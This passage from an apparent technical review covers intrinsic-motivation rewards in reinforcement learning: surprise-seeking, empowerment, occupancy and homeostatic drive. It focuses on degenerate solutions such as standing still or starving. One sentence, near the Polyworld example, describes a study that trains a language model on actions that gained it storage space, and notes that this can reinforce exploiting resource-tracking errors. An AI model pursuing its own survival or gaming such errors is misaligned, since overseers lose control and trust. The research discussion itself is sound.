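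### Choosing between more and less surprise

If surprise-minimisers suit unstable environments and surprise-seekers suit static ones, an agent could try both and keep whichever works. Earlier methods alternated between the two objectives on a fixed schedule. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer et al., 2024) lets the agent choose with a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm that learns which of several options works best. Before each episode, the bandit sets the reward to either log *p*_θ(*s*′) or −log *p*_θ(*s*′), usually picking the option with better results so far but sometimes trying the other. The policy also receives the bandit's choice as an input, because the same state can have opposite rewards in different episodes.

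The bandit can't judge the options by their rewards, because each is the negative of the other. Hugessen and colleagues instead use

*f* = |(*H*_episode − *H*_random)/*H*_random|,

where *H*_episode is the entropy of the density at the end of the episode and *H*_random is the average for an agent that acts at random. A random agent doesn't respond to what happens, so they take a large difference in either direction as a sign of control. For example, if a random agent's entropy is 10 bits, reducing it to 9 scores 0.1 and raising it to 14 scores 0.4, so the bandit comes to prefer more surprise.

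The experiments used 5 seeds per environment. In a maze, the adaptive agent learned to increase its surprise and consistently found the exit, while an agent that only minimised surprise stood still. In Tetris, the adaptive agent learned to reduce its surprise and regularly survived for the full 200 steps. In a third environment, catching randomly moving butterflies made the scene less varied. On a large map, the adaptive agent learned to minimise surprise and caught more than half of the butterflies.

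On a small map with the same kind of butterflies, the agent learned to avoid them. Even a random agent catches most of the butterflies there, so avoiding them changes the entropy about as much as catching them. When Hugessen and colleagues varied the number of butterflies on the large map, the agent avoided them when they were very common, caught nearly all of them when they were very rare, and alternated between the two at intermediate numbers. The feedback rewards whatever makes the agent differ most from a random one, whether or not the designer wanted that behaviour.

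In the original toy room, without the shaking, this feedback would send the agent to the corner. A random agent in this room has an entropy of about 4.42 bits, counting how often it sees each of the 26 observations. Raising the entropy to its maximum, log₂ 26 ≈ 4.70 bits, would score only about 0.06, while standing in the corner forever would lower it to 0 and score 1. The bandit avoids the dark room in a maze because a random agent covers little of the maze, so exploring raises entropy a lot. The bandit doesn't help where random movement already produces nearly all the variety available.

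Results were also mixed in games that Hugessen and colleagues had not designed for the purpose. In a simplified version of the Atari game *Freeway*, the adaptive agent scored about as well as an agent trained on the game's own reward. In simplified versions of *Seaquest*, *Space Invaders* and *Asterix*, good players and random players produced similar entropy, so controlling entropy gave the agent little information about how to play well.

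### A single reward for both kinds of environment

Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, try to avoid switching altogether. Their agent, PRIME, has one objective:

information gain about the environment's rules − λ × randomness that would remain if it knew them

λ sets the weight of the penalty. At first, the agent explores because it has much to learn. Once it knows the rules, only the penalty is left, and it prefers actions with predictable results. In the original toy room, an ideal version of this agent would investigate everything and then avoid the screen. It would have no reason to prefer the corner, the food or the panel over the other two.

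Furutanpey and Dustdar tested PRIME on small versions of the butterfly and maze environments with 15 seeds. In the results below, "Disagreement" is the curiosity method that rewards an agent when several models' predictions differ.

| Agent | Butterflies caught per episode | Best success rate in the maze during training |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.29 | 0% |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 1% |
| Disagreement | 1.72 | 100% |
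| RND | 3.26 | 100% |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 79% |
| Trained on the task reward | 4.11 | 93% |

SMiRL failed in the maze, as Berseth and colleagues' claim predicts, and did only slightly better than chance with the butterflies. RND's result is harder to reconcile with the claim, since RND seeks novelty and still caught more butterflies than SMiRL. Furutanpey and Dustdar expected RND to succeed because randomness is spread fairly evenly in these environments. If every place is about equally noisy, differences in prediction error mostly reflect how much the agent has left to learn in each place. A novelty-seeking agent is more likely to get stuck if one place is much noisier than the others, as in the toy room.

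PRIME's success with the butterflies also depends more on novelty than its objective suggests. It estimates information gain by counting how often it has been in each situation, and each situation includes the number of butterflies left. Each catch therefore leads to a situation it has seen less often, which increases its reward. Furutanpey and Dustdar describe PRIME as a novelty-seeker in this environment. They haven't yet compared it with Hugessen and colleagues' bandit.

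In the maze, PRIME's success rate fell from a peak of 79% to about 4% by the end of training. Furutanpey and Dustdar regard this as what their theory predicts, and suggest saving the agent at its peak and then training it on a task. Nothing in the maze disturbs the agent or runs out, so once it knows the way to the exit, it has no reason to go there again.

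## Energy and death: when inaction becomes fatal

An agent with nothing left to learn may still have to keep moving if it needs to eat. We can see how much this matters by adding an energy store to the toy room and leaving each agent's objective unchanged.

The store holds 10 units. Every step uses 1 unit, even if the agent does nothing, and any step that ends at the food refills the store. If a step ends with the store empty, the agent dies. It can never act again, and every later step scores 0. An agent that never moves now dies after 10 steps if it is in the corner, at the screen or at the panel, but it can still do nothing forever if it is at the food.

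Before it needed food, the agent rewarded for prediction error watched random pictures without a break. If it still does this, it earns 10 × 3 = 30 bits before it dies. If it walks to the food on every tenth step, it earns nothing on that step and 27 bits over the other nine, and it can repeat this forever. The best policy is therefore to eat once every ten steps and watch random pictures the rest of the time, which is still the degenerate solution except for the meals.

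Whether the agent eats at all depends on how it discounts the future. With one unit of energy left, it can see one more picture and die, or it can eat, which means going without a picture now but seeing many more later. If the discount factor γ is below about 0.5, the best policy is to see the last picture and die.

Empowerment, which measures how much an agent could affect what it observes next, gives a similar result. The agent stays at the panel for nine steps, eats on the tenth and then returns. It accumulates about 40 bits in each cycle, compared with about 42 in total if it stays at the panel until it starves.

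### When starving is the best policy

Hunger has the opposite effect on an agent that tries to keep its experience uniform. If the agent's reward falls as the places it visits become more varied, much as in SMiRL, its best option is to stay at the food. This is equivalent to staying in a dark room with a food supply, because the agent never goes hungry and never sees anything else.

To rule this out, suppose the agent can never spend two steps in a row at the food. The most uniform life it can lead is then nine steps in the corner followed by one at the food. The entropy of its location is

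−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

so living costs it an average of 0.47 bits a step. If it stays in the corner and starves, it pays nothing for ten steps and nothing after that. Starving is the optimal policy, and a better learning algorithm would find it sooner.

The sign of the reward explains the difference between these agents. If an agent earns a constant reward *c* at every step, lives for *T* steps and scores 0 after death, its return is

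*c*(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ).

A longer life increases this return if *c* is positive and reduces it if *c* is negative. If *c* is 0, the agent has no reason to prefer life or death. An agent rewarded for learning progress reaches this point once it knows the whole room. It may eat while it still has something to learn, but after that, starving doesn't reduce its return.

In a world without death, a designer can add the same number *b* to every reward without changing which policy is best, because every policy's return rises by *b*/(1 − γ). If agents can die, the bonus adds more to the return of policies that keep them alive longer. For the agent whose objective rewards a uniform life, a bonus of just over half a bit per step is enough to make eating the best policy when γ = 0.99. A single penalty of about 50 bits for dying would also work.

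Designers can change the reward's sign by accident. Many systems describe continuous quantities, such as position, with a probability density, whose value depends on the units. Suppose a robot's position follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The density at the centre is about 4 per metre, so a reward equal to its logarithm is about +2 bits. If the designer measures in millimetres, the density is about 0.004 and the reward is about −8 bits. The robot's behaviour is the same in both cases, but if it can die, only the first version rewards it for staying alive.

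### What happens after death

The result also depends on how the learning algorithm handles death. Training programs usually restart the environment after an agent dies. The algorithm may treat death as the end of all reward, or it may count rewards from the next life as if nothing had ended. If it counts them, and the agent restarts where it died with a full energy store, the agent can refill its store by starving, without penalty.

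The table shows the returns for γ = 0.99. Each agent starts in its preferred place with a full store.

| Reward | Eats every tenth step | Starves, and death scores 0 | Starves, and restarts with a full store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 271 | 29 | 300 |
| Empowerment | 403 | 41 | 425 |
| Learning progress, once the room is familiar | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniformity of places visited | −45 | 0 | 0 |
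| Uniformity, plus 1 for each step alive | 55 | 10 | 100 |

With restarts, no agent does better by eating than by starving, even if it receives a bonus for being alive. The energy store no longer creates survival pressure, although the agents still "die" every ten steps.

Restarts don't always have this effect. Burda and colleagues' curious Atari agents avoided dying because a restart returned them to familiar scenes, which earned little curiosity reward. A lethal environment therefore isn't enough to make an agent try to survive. The agent's objective also has to make being alive worth more than whatever follows death.

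### Four rooms with food

The maximum occupancy principle, which rewards agents for varied actions and, optionally, for varied outcomes, meets this condition. It measures variety as entropy, which is never negative. A dead agent has only one action left, so death is worth 0, and no living state is worth less.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the effect of hunger in a grid of four connected rooms, each with a small food source in one corner. Agents could move in eight directions or stay still. They lost one unit of energy at every step, whatever they did, and could move only while they had some left. In the main comparison, agents could store up to 100 units, and each visit to a food source added 10.

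The researchers compared three agents over 50,000 steps:

- The occupancy agent maximised the entropy of its future actions.
- The food-seeking agent earned a reward for food. It also took random actions at a rate chosen so that it survived as long as the occupancy agent.
- The random agent chose each action with equal probability.

The occupancy agent built up its energy and travelled through all four rooms. It visited every location, except when food sources provided very little energy. The food-seeking agent spent most of its time around one source and, on average, did not visit the whole area. The random agent died before getting far.

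The random agent is the most informative comparison because the occupancy agent would also choose its actions at random in open space without hunger. The difference between the two therefore comes from the walls and the need to eat. When its energy was low, the occupancy agent headed for food with almost no variation. With 5 units left and food nearby, its policy allowed only one action. It gave up some variety for a few steps because starving would have ended all later variety.

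Hunger can also limit an agent's attraction to noise, but only if the noise interferes with eating. In another version, movements in one room took the agent to a random neighbouring location, whatever it chose. Agents rewarded for unpredictable outcomes spent more time in this room when that reward had more weight, but less time when they gave more weight to the future, because they couldn't reliably reach food from there. The screen in the toy room doesn't interfere with eating, since an agent can watch it until the last moment and still walk straight to the food.

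An empowerment agent in the four rooms went back and forth between a food source and the middle of a room, where it could reach the most places. Hunger forced it to make these trips, but they never varied. The toy room's panel agent followed the same pattern.

### Staying alive by standing still

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found that an agent that receives a reward of 1 for every step alive and 0 after death often shows little variety in its behaviour. They trained such an agent to control a simulated four-legged robot, which died if its body touched the ground or rose too high. Its most common speed was close to zero. Standing still was safe, and walking brought no extra reward. An occupancy agent with the same body and a similar average lifespan learned to walk around, and sometimes jumped and spun.

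When the researchers added hunger and a food source, the occupancy agent walked directly to the food if it started far away. After eating, it wandered off in various directions.

Behavior under the two objectives differed less, but still visibly, when standing still was dangerous. A simulated cat chased a simulated mouse in a grid with one food source and a safe home. Mice with either objective learned to lure the cat around an obstacle and then eat while the food was unguarded. The occupancy mouse ran clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, while the mouse rewarded for survival ran clockwise in up to 90% of cases. The occupancy mouse also fled from the cat when it had plenty of energy, but risked being caught when it was close to starving.

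The cat and the hunger were enough for both mice to learn a fairly complicated trick. The second mouse had no need to vary it, because one reliable route satisfied its objective. Survival pressure sets a minimum standard for behaviour, and an agent rewarded only for surviving has no reason to exceed it.

### Is death a quiet state?

These results depend on modelling death as an absorbing state with no entropy. Kiefer objects that this is physically unrealistic. When an organism dies, the boundary between it and its surroundings breaks down and its matter disperses, so its physical entropy is much higher than in life. An agent that seeks only entropy should therefore seek death.

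If an occupancy agent in the toy room gives equal weight to varied actions and unpredictable outcomes, each step it is alive is worth at most log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits. Suppose that after death its remains drifted at random among 1,000 equally likely arrangements, and the objective still counted them. Each step after death would then be worth almost 10 bits, so the best policy would be to die as soon as possible.

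Kiefer argues that we can ignore what happens to an agent's remains, on the grounds that the agent no longer exists, only if we already distinguish the agent from the rest of the world. In the experiments, the designers make this distinction by dividing the system into actions and states, and by deciding that a dead agent has no actions. Kiefer concludes that the survival instinct comes partly from this division, not from maximising entropy alone.

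The objection is weaker against the experiments, because most of them counted only the variety of the agent's actions. Scattered remains don't choose actions, so they would score 0 however disorderly they were. But the objection still shows that designers can't get a wish to live from entropy without first specifying what counts as the agent.

Agents that minimise entropy have the reverse problem. They starve if death is modelled as uniform, but eat if it is modelled as disorderly and the disorder is penalised. Active inference builds in something similar through an organism's set points. The designer can therefore make either kind of agent seek or avoid death by changing only how death is modelled.

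### Lava in a block world

Hunger or an approaching danger can make inaction fatal. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge and colleagues (2014) placed agents in a three-dimensional world of earth blocks inspired by *Minecraft*. An agent could walk, climb one block, pick up or place a block, destroy the block it was carrying, or do nothing.

Before each action, the program estimated the empowerment of every state the agent could reach next. It simulated 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions from each one and took the logarithm of the number of different end positions. The agent then moved to the state with the highest estimate.

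Any agent next to lava died, and its movement commands then had no effect. A dead agent can reach only one position, so its empowerment is log 1 = 0. The agents therefore avoided lava without any separate penalty for dying.

In one experiment, a line of lava separated the agent from a larger area. Blocks on either side held the lava in place, so the agent was safe where it was. It still usually picked up a block, placed it over the lava and crossed. The objective of having more reachable positions was enough to make it build a bridge.

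In another, lava started above the ground and spread every five turns until it covered any unprotected surface. An agent that did nothing would have died. At first the agents mostly ignored the lava, because it blocked few of the positions they could reach. They wandered, dug and moved blocks around. As the lava came closer, they usually adopted one of three strategies:

- Most often, they placed a block at the level of the lava and climbed onto it, making an island. Some then built bridges to other blocks.
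- Some dug a hole, sealed it above them and excavated tunnels.
- Others used blocks or trenches to stop the lava from spreading, which preserved part of the surface.

In about 50 trials, no agent touched the lava. The agents' earlier digging and building influenced which strategy they chose. The underground agents ended up with more freedom of movement than those on islands, but entering the hole first sharply reduced their empowerment.

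Salge and colleagues acknowledge that a large penalty for touching lava would also have kept agents alive. They argue that this penalty would only make agents avoid lava, while their own agents also built tunnels and bridges that gave them more room.

Two features of the experiment limit what it implies for learning agents. First, the agents had an exact simulation of their world, so they could see the consequences of lava without touching it. An agent that has to learn from experience may need to die several times before it learns to avoid lava. Second, the agents didn't have to respond to the danger for long. Some stood on an island made of a single block and did nothing for the rest of the run. Once an agent had made itself safe, inaction was again a good policy, as it is for the owner of a finished house in SMiRL's example.

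Hunger is potentially more useful than a one-time threat because an agent can wall off lava permanently but has to eat again every time its energy runs down. A designer can still make hunger too easy to satisfy, for example by letting the agent live next to an endless supply of food.

### Curious agents in Crafter

Hafner (2021) introduced the game Crafter in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, partly because, he argues, players in earlier test environments "can often survive by doing nothing", which allows degenerate solutions to intrinsic objectives.

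Crafter is a simplified, two-dimensional game similar to *Minecraft*. The player's levels of food, water and rest fall over time. When any of them reaches zero, the player loses health, and dies when no health is left. The player drinks from lakes, eats cows or ripe plants, and needs shelter from zombies to sleep safely. Every episode has a new map, so the player can't memorise a route to food. Hafner measures progress with 22 achievements, from collecting a sapling to mining a diamond.

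Hafner trained two kinds of agent without any reward from the game. RND sought novelty, and Plan2Explore used a learned model of the world to plan for information gain. Each trained for 1 million steps, and he repeated the training 10 times. The figures below show the percentage of episodes in which agents managed each achievement at least once. For comparison, they include DreamerV2, which learned from rewards for achievements and for changes in health.

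| Achievement | Random actions | RND | Plan2Explore | DreamerV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drink water | 9.3 | 52.1 | 48.7 | 80.0 |
| Eat a cow | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 17.1 |
| Wake up after sleeping | 93.6 | 7.8 | 47.8 | 92.8 |
| Collect wood | 24.4 | 49.6 | 46.8 | 92.7 |
| Build a table | 4.4 | 16.7 | 16.3 | 85.7 |

Hafner also combines the results for all 22 achievements into a score that gives extra weight to rare successes. Random actions scored 1.6%, RND 2.0%, Plan2Explore 2.1% and DreamerV2 10.0%. Human experts, who had instructions and several hours of practice, scored 50.5%.

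The curious agents drank about five times as often as agents acting at random, built more tables, and occasionally collected coal. But they hardly ever ate. Hafner describes Plan2Explore as foraging more often to survive longer, although the difference between 0.4% and 0.7% is very small. An agent that doesn't eat will starve if nothing else kills it first, so these agents had not learned to meet all the needs the game imposes.

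One reason may be that the agents' value function continued to count rewards after a restart, so dying did not end all reward. Hafner chose this because it helps exploration in environments with separate episodes. In Crafter, a restart leads to a new map, which a novelty-seeking agent might find more interesting than the one where it died. Hafner didn't test whether counting rewards after a restart made the agents less careful. Retraining them with death as an absorbing state could show whether it did.

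Another possible reason is that a million steps were too few. When Hafner trained DreamerV2 on the game's rewards for 50 million steps, it learned to dig shelters, block their entrances with stones and, sometimes, defend plantations that gave it a steady supply of food. Agents can therefore learn elaborate survival behaviour in the game, but this one was rewarded for achievements and penalised for losing health. We can't infer from its behaviour what curiosity would have produced with the same amount of training.

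### People in the same game

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) found in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* that people can learn Crafter without a score. They let 24 adults and 26 children play a slightly easier version for up to 20 minutes. The players watched a short video about the controls but were given no goal. The researchers compared them with agents trained for 1 million steps, with 13 runs for each of three rewards. NovelD rewarded agents for crossing from familiar to novel situations, APT rewarded them for reaching a wide variety of states, and the third rewarded achievements and health.

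Adults beat both kinds of intrinsically motivated agent on all five measures of exploration. Agents trained on achievements also beat the intrinsically motivated ones on most measures. Agents needed more than 100 times as many steps as people to reach a similar level.

The comparison somewhat favors the humans, because the agents had to learn everything from scratch. More than half of the adults and about three quarters of the children had played *Minecraft*, so they probably already knew that trees provide wood and that they should avoid monsters.

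The result for APT is harder to explain by prior knowledge. APT was supposed to maximise the variety of its states, yet it achieved less variety than the other trained agents. This doesn't look like a degenerate solution, since APT fell short on variety itself. It may not have learned well enough, or it may have found variety that Lidayan and colleagues didn't count. They measured what the player was facing, what it carried and whether its condition had improved, while APT used its own abstract description of the game.

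Human players who got further also tended to have higher entropy and empowerment. Information gain showed no such relationship, possibly because a player can gain information by trying many useless actions in every situation. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept increasing. Lidayan and colleagues suggest rewarding agents for variety first and control later. The data can't establish that entropy or empowerment motivated the players, because anyone who is good at the game, whatever their motivation, will see and control more of it.

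Neither study shows how much hunger contributed. To measure that, researchers would have to train the same agents in the same game with and without hunger.

### Belikov's proposed test

Belikov has proposed an experiment with this kind of comparison, though he has not reported any results. Its agents are predators that have to find food or catch prey. Each has an energy level *e*, which changes according to

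*e*ₜ₊₁ = *e*ₜ − *c*(*a*ₜ) + foodₜ,

where *c*(*a*ₜ) is the energy used by the agent's action. The level can't fall below 0 or rise above a maximum. Eating earns no reward, but energy affects how well the agent can move:

actual movement = *m*(*e*) × intended movement + σ(*e*) × random noise.

As energy falls, *m* shrinks and σ grows, so the agent becomes weaker and clumsier. In one version Belikov suggests, σ is −ln(*e*/*e*_max), up to some limit. The noise is then 0 when the energy store is full, about 0.7 when it is half full and about 2.3 when it is a tenth full.

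Clumsiness makes the results of an action harder to predict, which lowers empowerment. Belikov therefore expects an agent that seeks control to avoid low energy without being told to. It should look for food, play, and return for more food before it becomes too weak. The tests would include a controllable toy, a noisy television, a channel for messages between predators, and prey that try to escape. Belikov would record the agents' average energy, time spent on toys, area covered, hunger when they start moving steadily towards prey, and speed of recovery from their lowest energy.

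Two of his comparisons matter most. The first would stop energy from affecting movement, to show whether agents look for food because they need it. The second would replace prey with stationary food. A curious agent might chase prey because its movements are hard to predict, and this could look like hunger even if the agent ignored its energy.

The toy room suggests that hunger alone won't stop agents from camping. A predator could spend 90% of its time on a toy and leave only to eat. Its average energy could still look healthy, but measuring the time it spends on toys would reveal the camping.

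Noise in an agent's own movements reduces its reward if it seeks control, but could increase its reward if it seeks prediction error. Because Belikov's equations don't kill an agent when its energy reaches 0, an agent that seeks prediction error might do best to stay hungry and watch its own unpredictable movements. This would be a version of the noisy-TV problem in which the agent itself is the source of the noise.

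Belikov specifies that every action uses energy. This has to include standing still, because otherwise an agent rewarded for what it could do, rather than what it does, could keep maximum control by never moving.

### The cost of giving birth

Leaving out a single penalty of this kind led to a well-known case in artificial life, the field that simulates evolving creatures. In the 1990s, Larry Yaeger built Polyworld, in which creatures with small neural networks moved around, ate, fought and mated. They needed energy to survive, so a creature that did nothing would starve.

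In an early version, however, parents lost no energy when a child was born. One species evolved to stay in roughly the same place and spend most of its time mating. It then ate its children, or mated with them to produce more children to eat. Yaeger called these creatures "indolent cannibals".

Evolution shaped this behaviour by favouring creatures that survived and reproduced, so there was no intrinsic objective to choose badly. *Survival is the Only Reward* (Dodgson, Alhajir et al., 2026) applies a related form of selection to a language model by training it on actions that gained it storage space. Selection by survival reinforces any behaviour that works, including exploiting errors in how the environment tracks resources.

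Suppose a newborn creature contains 10 units of energy, none of which comes from its parents. Every birth then creates 10 units from nothing, and a parent can gain energy by eating its child without having to look for food. If the parents had to supply those 10 units, eating the child could at most return the energy they had given it, and they would still need another source of energy to stay alive.

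## Rewards for keeping the body near its set points

In the environments with hunger, food mattered only because a starved agent could earn no more reward. A designer can instead reward the agent directly for keeping internal quantities such as energy, water and temperature near their set points. By Oudeyer and Kaplan's strict definition, this homeostatic reward isn't intrinsic.

In the 1940s, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, an early machine based on this principle. Its connected units disturbed one another's readings. Whenever a reading left its safe range, the machine kept switching to new random settings until all the readings stayed in range. *Homeostatic Agent for General Environment* (Yoshida, 2018) describes homeostats as general-purpose learning machines that nobody could scale up, because they searched at random. If a larger machine had ten switches with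 ten positions each, and only one combination worked, it would need ten billion tries on average. The homeostat also did nothing once its readings were stable, until something disturbed it.

### Drive and drive reduction

Reinforcement learning usually searches more efficiently, but it needs a reward. Keramati and Gutkin, in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, supplied one in 2011 by turning an older psychological theory into a formula. Clark Hull had argued in 1943 that animals learn whatever reduces a drive, such as hunger. Keramati and Gutkin define drive as the distance between the body's state and its set points:

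*D* = (Σ |*s*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ|ⁿ)¹ᐟᵐ

Here *h*ᵢ is the current level of variable *i*, *s*ᵢ is its set point, and *n* and *m* control how quickly drive grows with distance. If both are 2, *D* is ordinary straight-line distance. The reward for a step is the reduction in drive:

*r* = *D*(before) − *D*(after)

A meal therefore earns a positive reward if the agent is hungry and a negative one if it is already full. If there is only one need, and *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, drive is the square of the deficit. One unit of food then earns 25 − 16 = 9 for an agent five units short, but only 4 − 1 = 3 for an agent two units short.

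*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) requires *n* > *m* > 1, so that hunger makes food more rewarding and thirst makes it less rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin's 2011 paper and a recent review, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025), have *m* > *n* instead. The reversed order looks like a mistake, because with one need it would make the same meal less rewarding to a hungrier animal.

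If an organism occupies each bodily state with a probability proportional to e⁻ᴰ, as Keramati and Gutkin propose, then the surprise of a state equals its drive D plus a constant. The set points then play the same role as the fixed expectations in Friston's reply to the dark room objection.

### The proof, and why discounting matters

An agent that maximises drive reduction might seem likely to make itself hungry so that it can enjoy eating. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with discounting, it is better off staying close to its set points. Writing *D*₀, *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on for the drive at successive steps, the return is

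(*D*₀ − *D*₁) + γ(*D*₁ − *D*₂) + γ²(*D*₂ − *D*₃) + …

Each drive after the first appears twice, once with a minus sign when the agent arrives at it and once with a plus sign, discounted by one more step, when the agent leaves it. Collecting the terms gives

return = *D*₀ − (1 − γ)(*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + γ²*D*₃ + …).

The agent can't change *D*₀, and 1 − γ is positive if γ is below 1, so the policy with the highest return is the one with the smallest discounted sum of future drives. Since drive is never negative, the return can't exceed *D*₀.

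Suppose an agent starts with a drive of 4 and γ = 0.9. It can reach its set point in several ways:

| Drive at successive steps | Discounted sum of future drives | Return with γ = 0.9 | Return with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 4.00 | 4 |
| 4, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2.00 | 3.80 | 4 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 0 | 10.84 | 2.92 | 4 |
| 4, 6, 8, 0, 0 | 13.20 | 2.68 | 4 |

In the last row, the agent gets hungrier before it eats and earns a reward of 8 for the meal. Discounting makes this the worst of the four options, because the earlier penalties count for more than the later reward. Without it, all four tie, so an agent could let its body drift dangerously far from the set point without losing any return, as long as it eventually came back.

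The same cancellation is why potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best. If the potential of a state is −*D*, the shaping bonus is *D* − γ*D*′, where *D*′ is the drive at the next step. Drive reduction equals this bonus minus (1 − γ)*D*′. The best policy therefore depends only on this last term, a penalty equal to 1% of the drive per step if γ = 0.99 and zero if γ = 1.

Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this explains why animals discount future rewards at all. But the argument depends on rewarding changes in drive. An agent penalised at each step for its current drive would receive undiscounted totals of 0, −2, −12 and −14 in the four cases, and would prefer the direct route without discounting.

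Even so, rewarding the change seems to work better in practice. Yoshida et al. (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, trained simulated bodies with several homeostatic rewards from earlier research, and the reward based on the change in drive performed best. One possible reason is that penalizing drive itself never gives the agent a positive reward, so dying early can reduce the total penalty.

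### When inaction is optimal

The formula for the return also shows when a homeostatic agent should do nothing. The return reaches its maximum of *D*₀ only if the drive is 0 at every later step. An agent already at its set points can achieve this by doing nothing if its body stays as it is. In *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) identify this as a flaw in the original theory, which assumed that the body doesn't change while the agent is inactive. Under that assumption, an agent that has reached its set points never needs to act again.

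Making the body use energy does not by itself solve the problem. If the set point in the toy room is a full energy store of 10 units, an agent that stays at the food has a drive of 0 forever. An agent that starts there but spends nine steps elsewhere before each meal goes through drives of 1 to 9, and its return is about −4.5 if γ = 0.99. The agent rewarded for prediction error left the food to watch the screen, but the homeostatic agent has no reason to leave. The only effect of hunger is that it stays at the food instead of in the corner.

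A lower set point would make the agent leave the food. If it preferred a store of 5 units but every visit filled the store to 10, it would have to walk away and use up the excess. Eating every eighth step would minimize its average distance from the set point, at 2.25 units. This works only if being too full counts as a deviation. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) contrasts drives that measure distance in both directions with drives that count only deficits, under which a sated agent wouldn't deliberately make itself hungry again. Even with a drive that counts both excesses and deficits, the agent could spend the seven steps between meals facing the blank wall.

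Adding a reward for eating to get agents to forage would make them overeat. Keramati and Gutkin model very tasty food by adding a fixed bonus *T* to the reward for each portion. If drive is the squared distance from the set point and a portion contains *K* units, this is equivalent to raising the set point by *T*/(2*K*). A bonus of 4 on portions of 1 unit therefore makes the agent aim for a level 2 units too high. In their simulation, agents that started 50 units below the set point settled at it when they ate ordinary food, and above it when they ate the tasty version.

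### Needs that compete

We can rule out standing at the food by giving the agent a second need that it must meet elsewhere. Suppose the corner of the toy room now contains water, and the agent has a water store that works like its energy store. An agent that stays at the food dies of thirst after ten steps, and one that stays at the water starves. The agent can refill at most one store per step, so its drive is never below 1. Walking back and forth between the food and the water keeps the drive at exactly 1, so this behavior is optimal.

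The agent can no longer satisfy its objective by doing nothing, but its new behaviour is hardly richer. It never visits the screen or the panel. A third need in a third place would add another stop to its route, which it would still repeat forever. In general, inaction fails when needs return by themselves and no single place meets them all. The agent has to do more than follow a fixed route only if meeting one need also interferes with meeting another, or if the resources are hard to find or reach.

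The shape of the drive function affects how needs compete. Suppose an agent is 8 units short of food and 2 units short of water, and can make up 2 units of either.

| Drive function | Reward for eating | Reward for drinking | Reward for eating if it also lacks 8 units of water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of deficits | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Straight-line distance | 1.92 | 0.25 | 1.31 |
| Squared distance | 28 | 4 | 28 |

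If the reward is the reduction in the sum of the deficits, reducing either deficit by the same amount earns the same immediate reward, even if one need is more urgent. The other two functions give more reward for reducing the larger deficit. Only straight-line distance also makes food less rewarding to a thirsty agent. Keramati and Gutkin connect this effect to experiments in which thirst suppressed animals' responses for food.

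Bodily variables can also interact. In their review, Yoshida and colleagues give the example of a fever during an infection, which moves body temperature away from its set point but helps return immune signals to normal. The best policy may therefore increase drive temporarily to reduce it over the long term. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) gives agents vulnerable bodies, in which a poor internal state makes it harder for the agent to look after itself. This resembles Belikov's hungry predator, which becomes clumsy and so worse at catching food.

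Predictable disturbances can also make an agent act while it is still at its set point. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which rats got the same cue each day before an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the rats got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance.

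Hull's theory struggled to explain this, because warming up at a normal temperature increases drive. Keramati and Gutkin simulated agents that could either warm up or do nothing after the cue. The agents learned to warm up, because the small deviation prevented a larger one later. If their temperature had never been disturbed, they would have learned to do nothing from the same reward.

Guttenberg and colleagues require the constraints in homeostatic motivations to be "non-trivial to satisfy". The two-need toy room barely meets this condition, so the agent spends all its time walking between two places.

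### Homeokinesis

The roboticist Ralf Der changed what the robot keeps stable instead of giving it needs. He and René Liebscher had started with robots that learned to make their own sensor readings predictable. In *True autonomy from self-organized adaptivity*, they note that "do nothing" is always a trivial solution to this objective. In a still room, a motionless robot's readings never change.

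Their first remedy was to drive the robot forward at a fixed speed and let it learn only how to steer. They used a Khepera, a miniature wheeled robot with eight infrared sensors. Its model predicted that each reading would stay the same, so the robot learned to steer to keep its readings constant. Within a few minutes, it learned to follow a wall if it started near one, or to keep a table-tennis ball between its front sensors if someone held the ball there for a while. It learned to keep the ball there even with a damaged front sensor. These behaviours are more interesting than standing still, but the robot moved only because its designers had fixed its forward speed.

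Their second remedy reverses the direction of prediction. The robot looks at its latest readings and reconstructs what the previous ones must have been. The difference between the reconstruction and the real earlier readings is the time-loop error, and the robot adjusts its controller to reduce it. To see why this produces movement, suppose a robot's speed changes according to

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *cx*ₜ + ξ,

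where *c* is a setting of the controller and ξ is a random disturbance, such as a slipping wheel. If *c* is between 0 and 1, the robot slows down until it is at rest apart from small disturbances. If *c* is above 1, any small movement grows.

A model that predicts the next speed as *cx*ₜ has a squared error of ξ² whatever *c* is, so predicting forwards gives the robot no reason to leave its resting state. Reconstructing the earlier speed means dividing the later one by *c*:

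*x*ₜ₊₁/*c* = *x*ₜ + ξ/*c*

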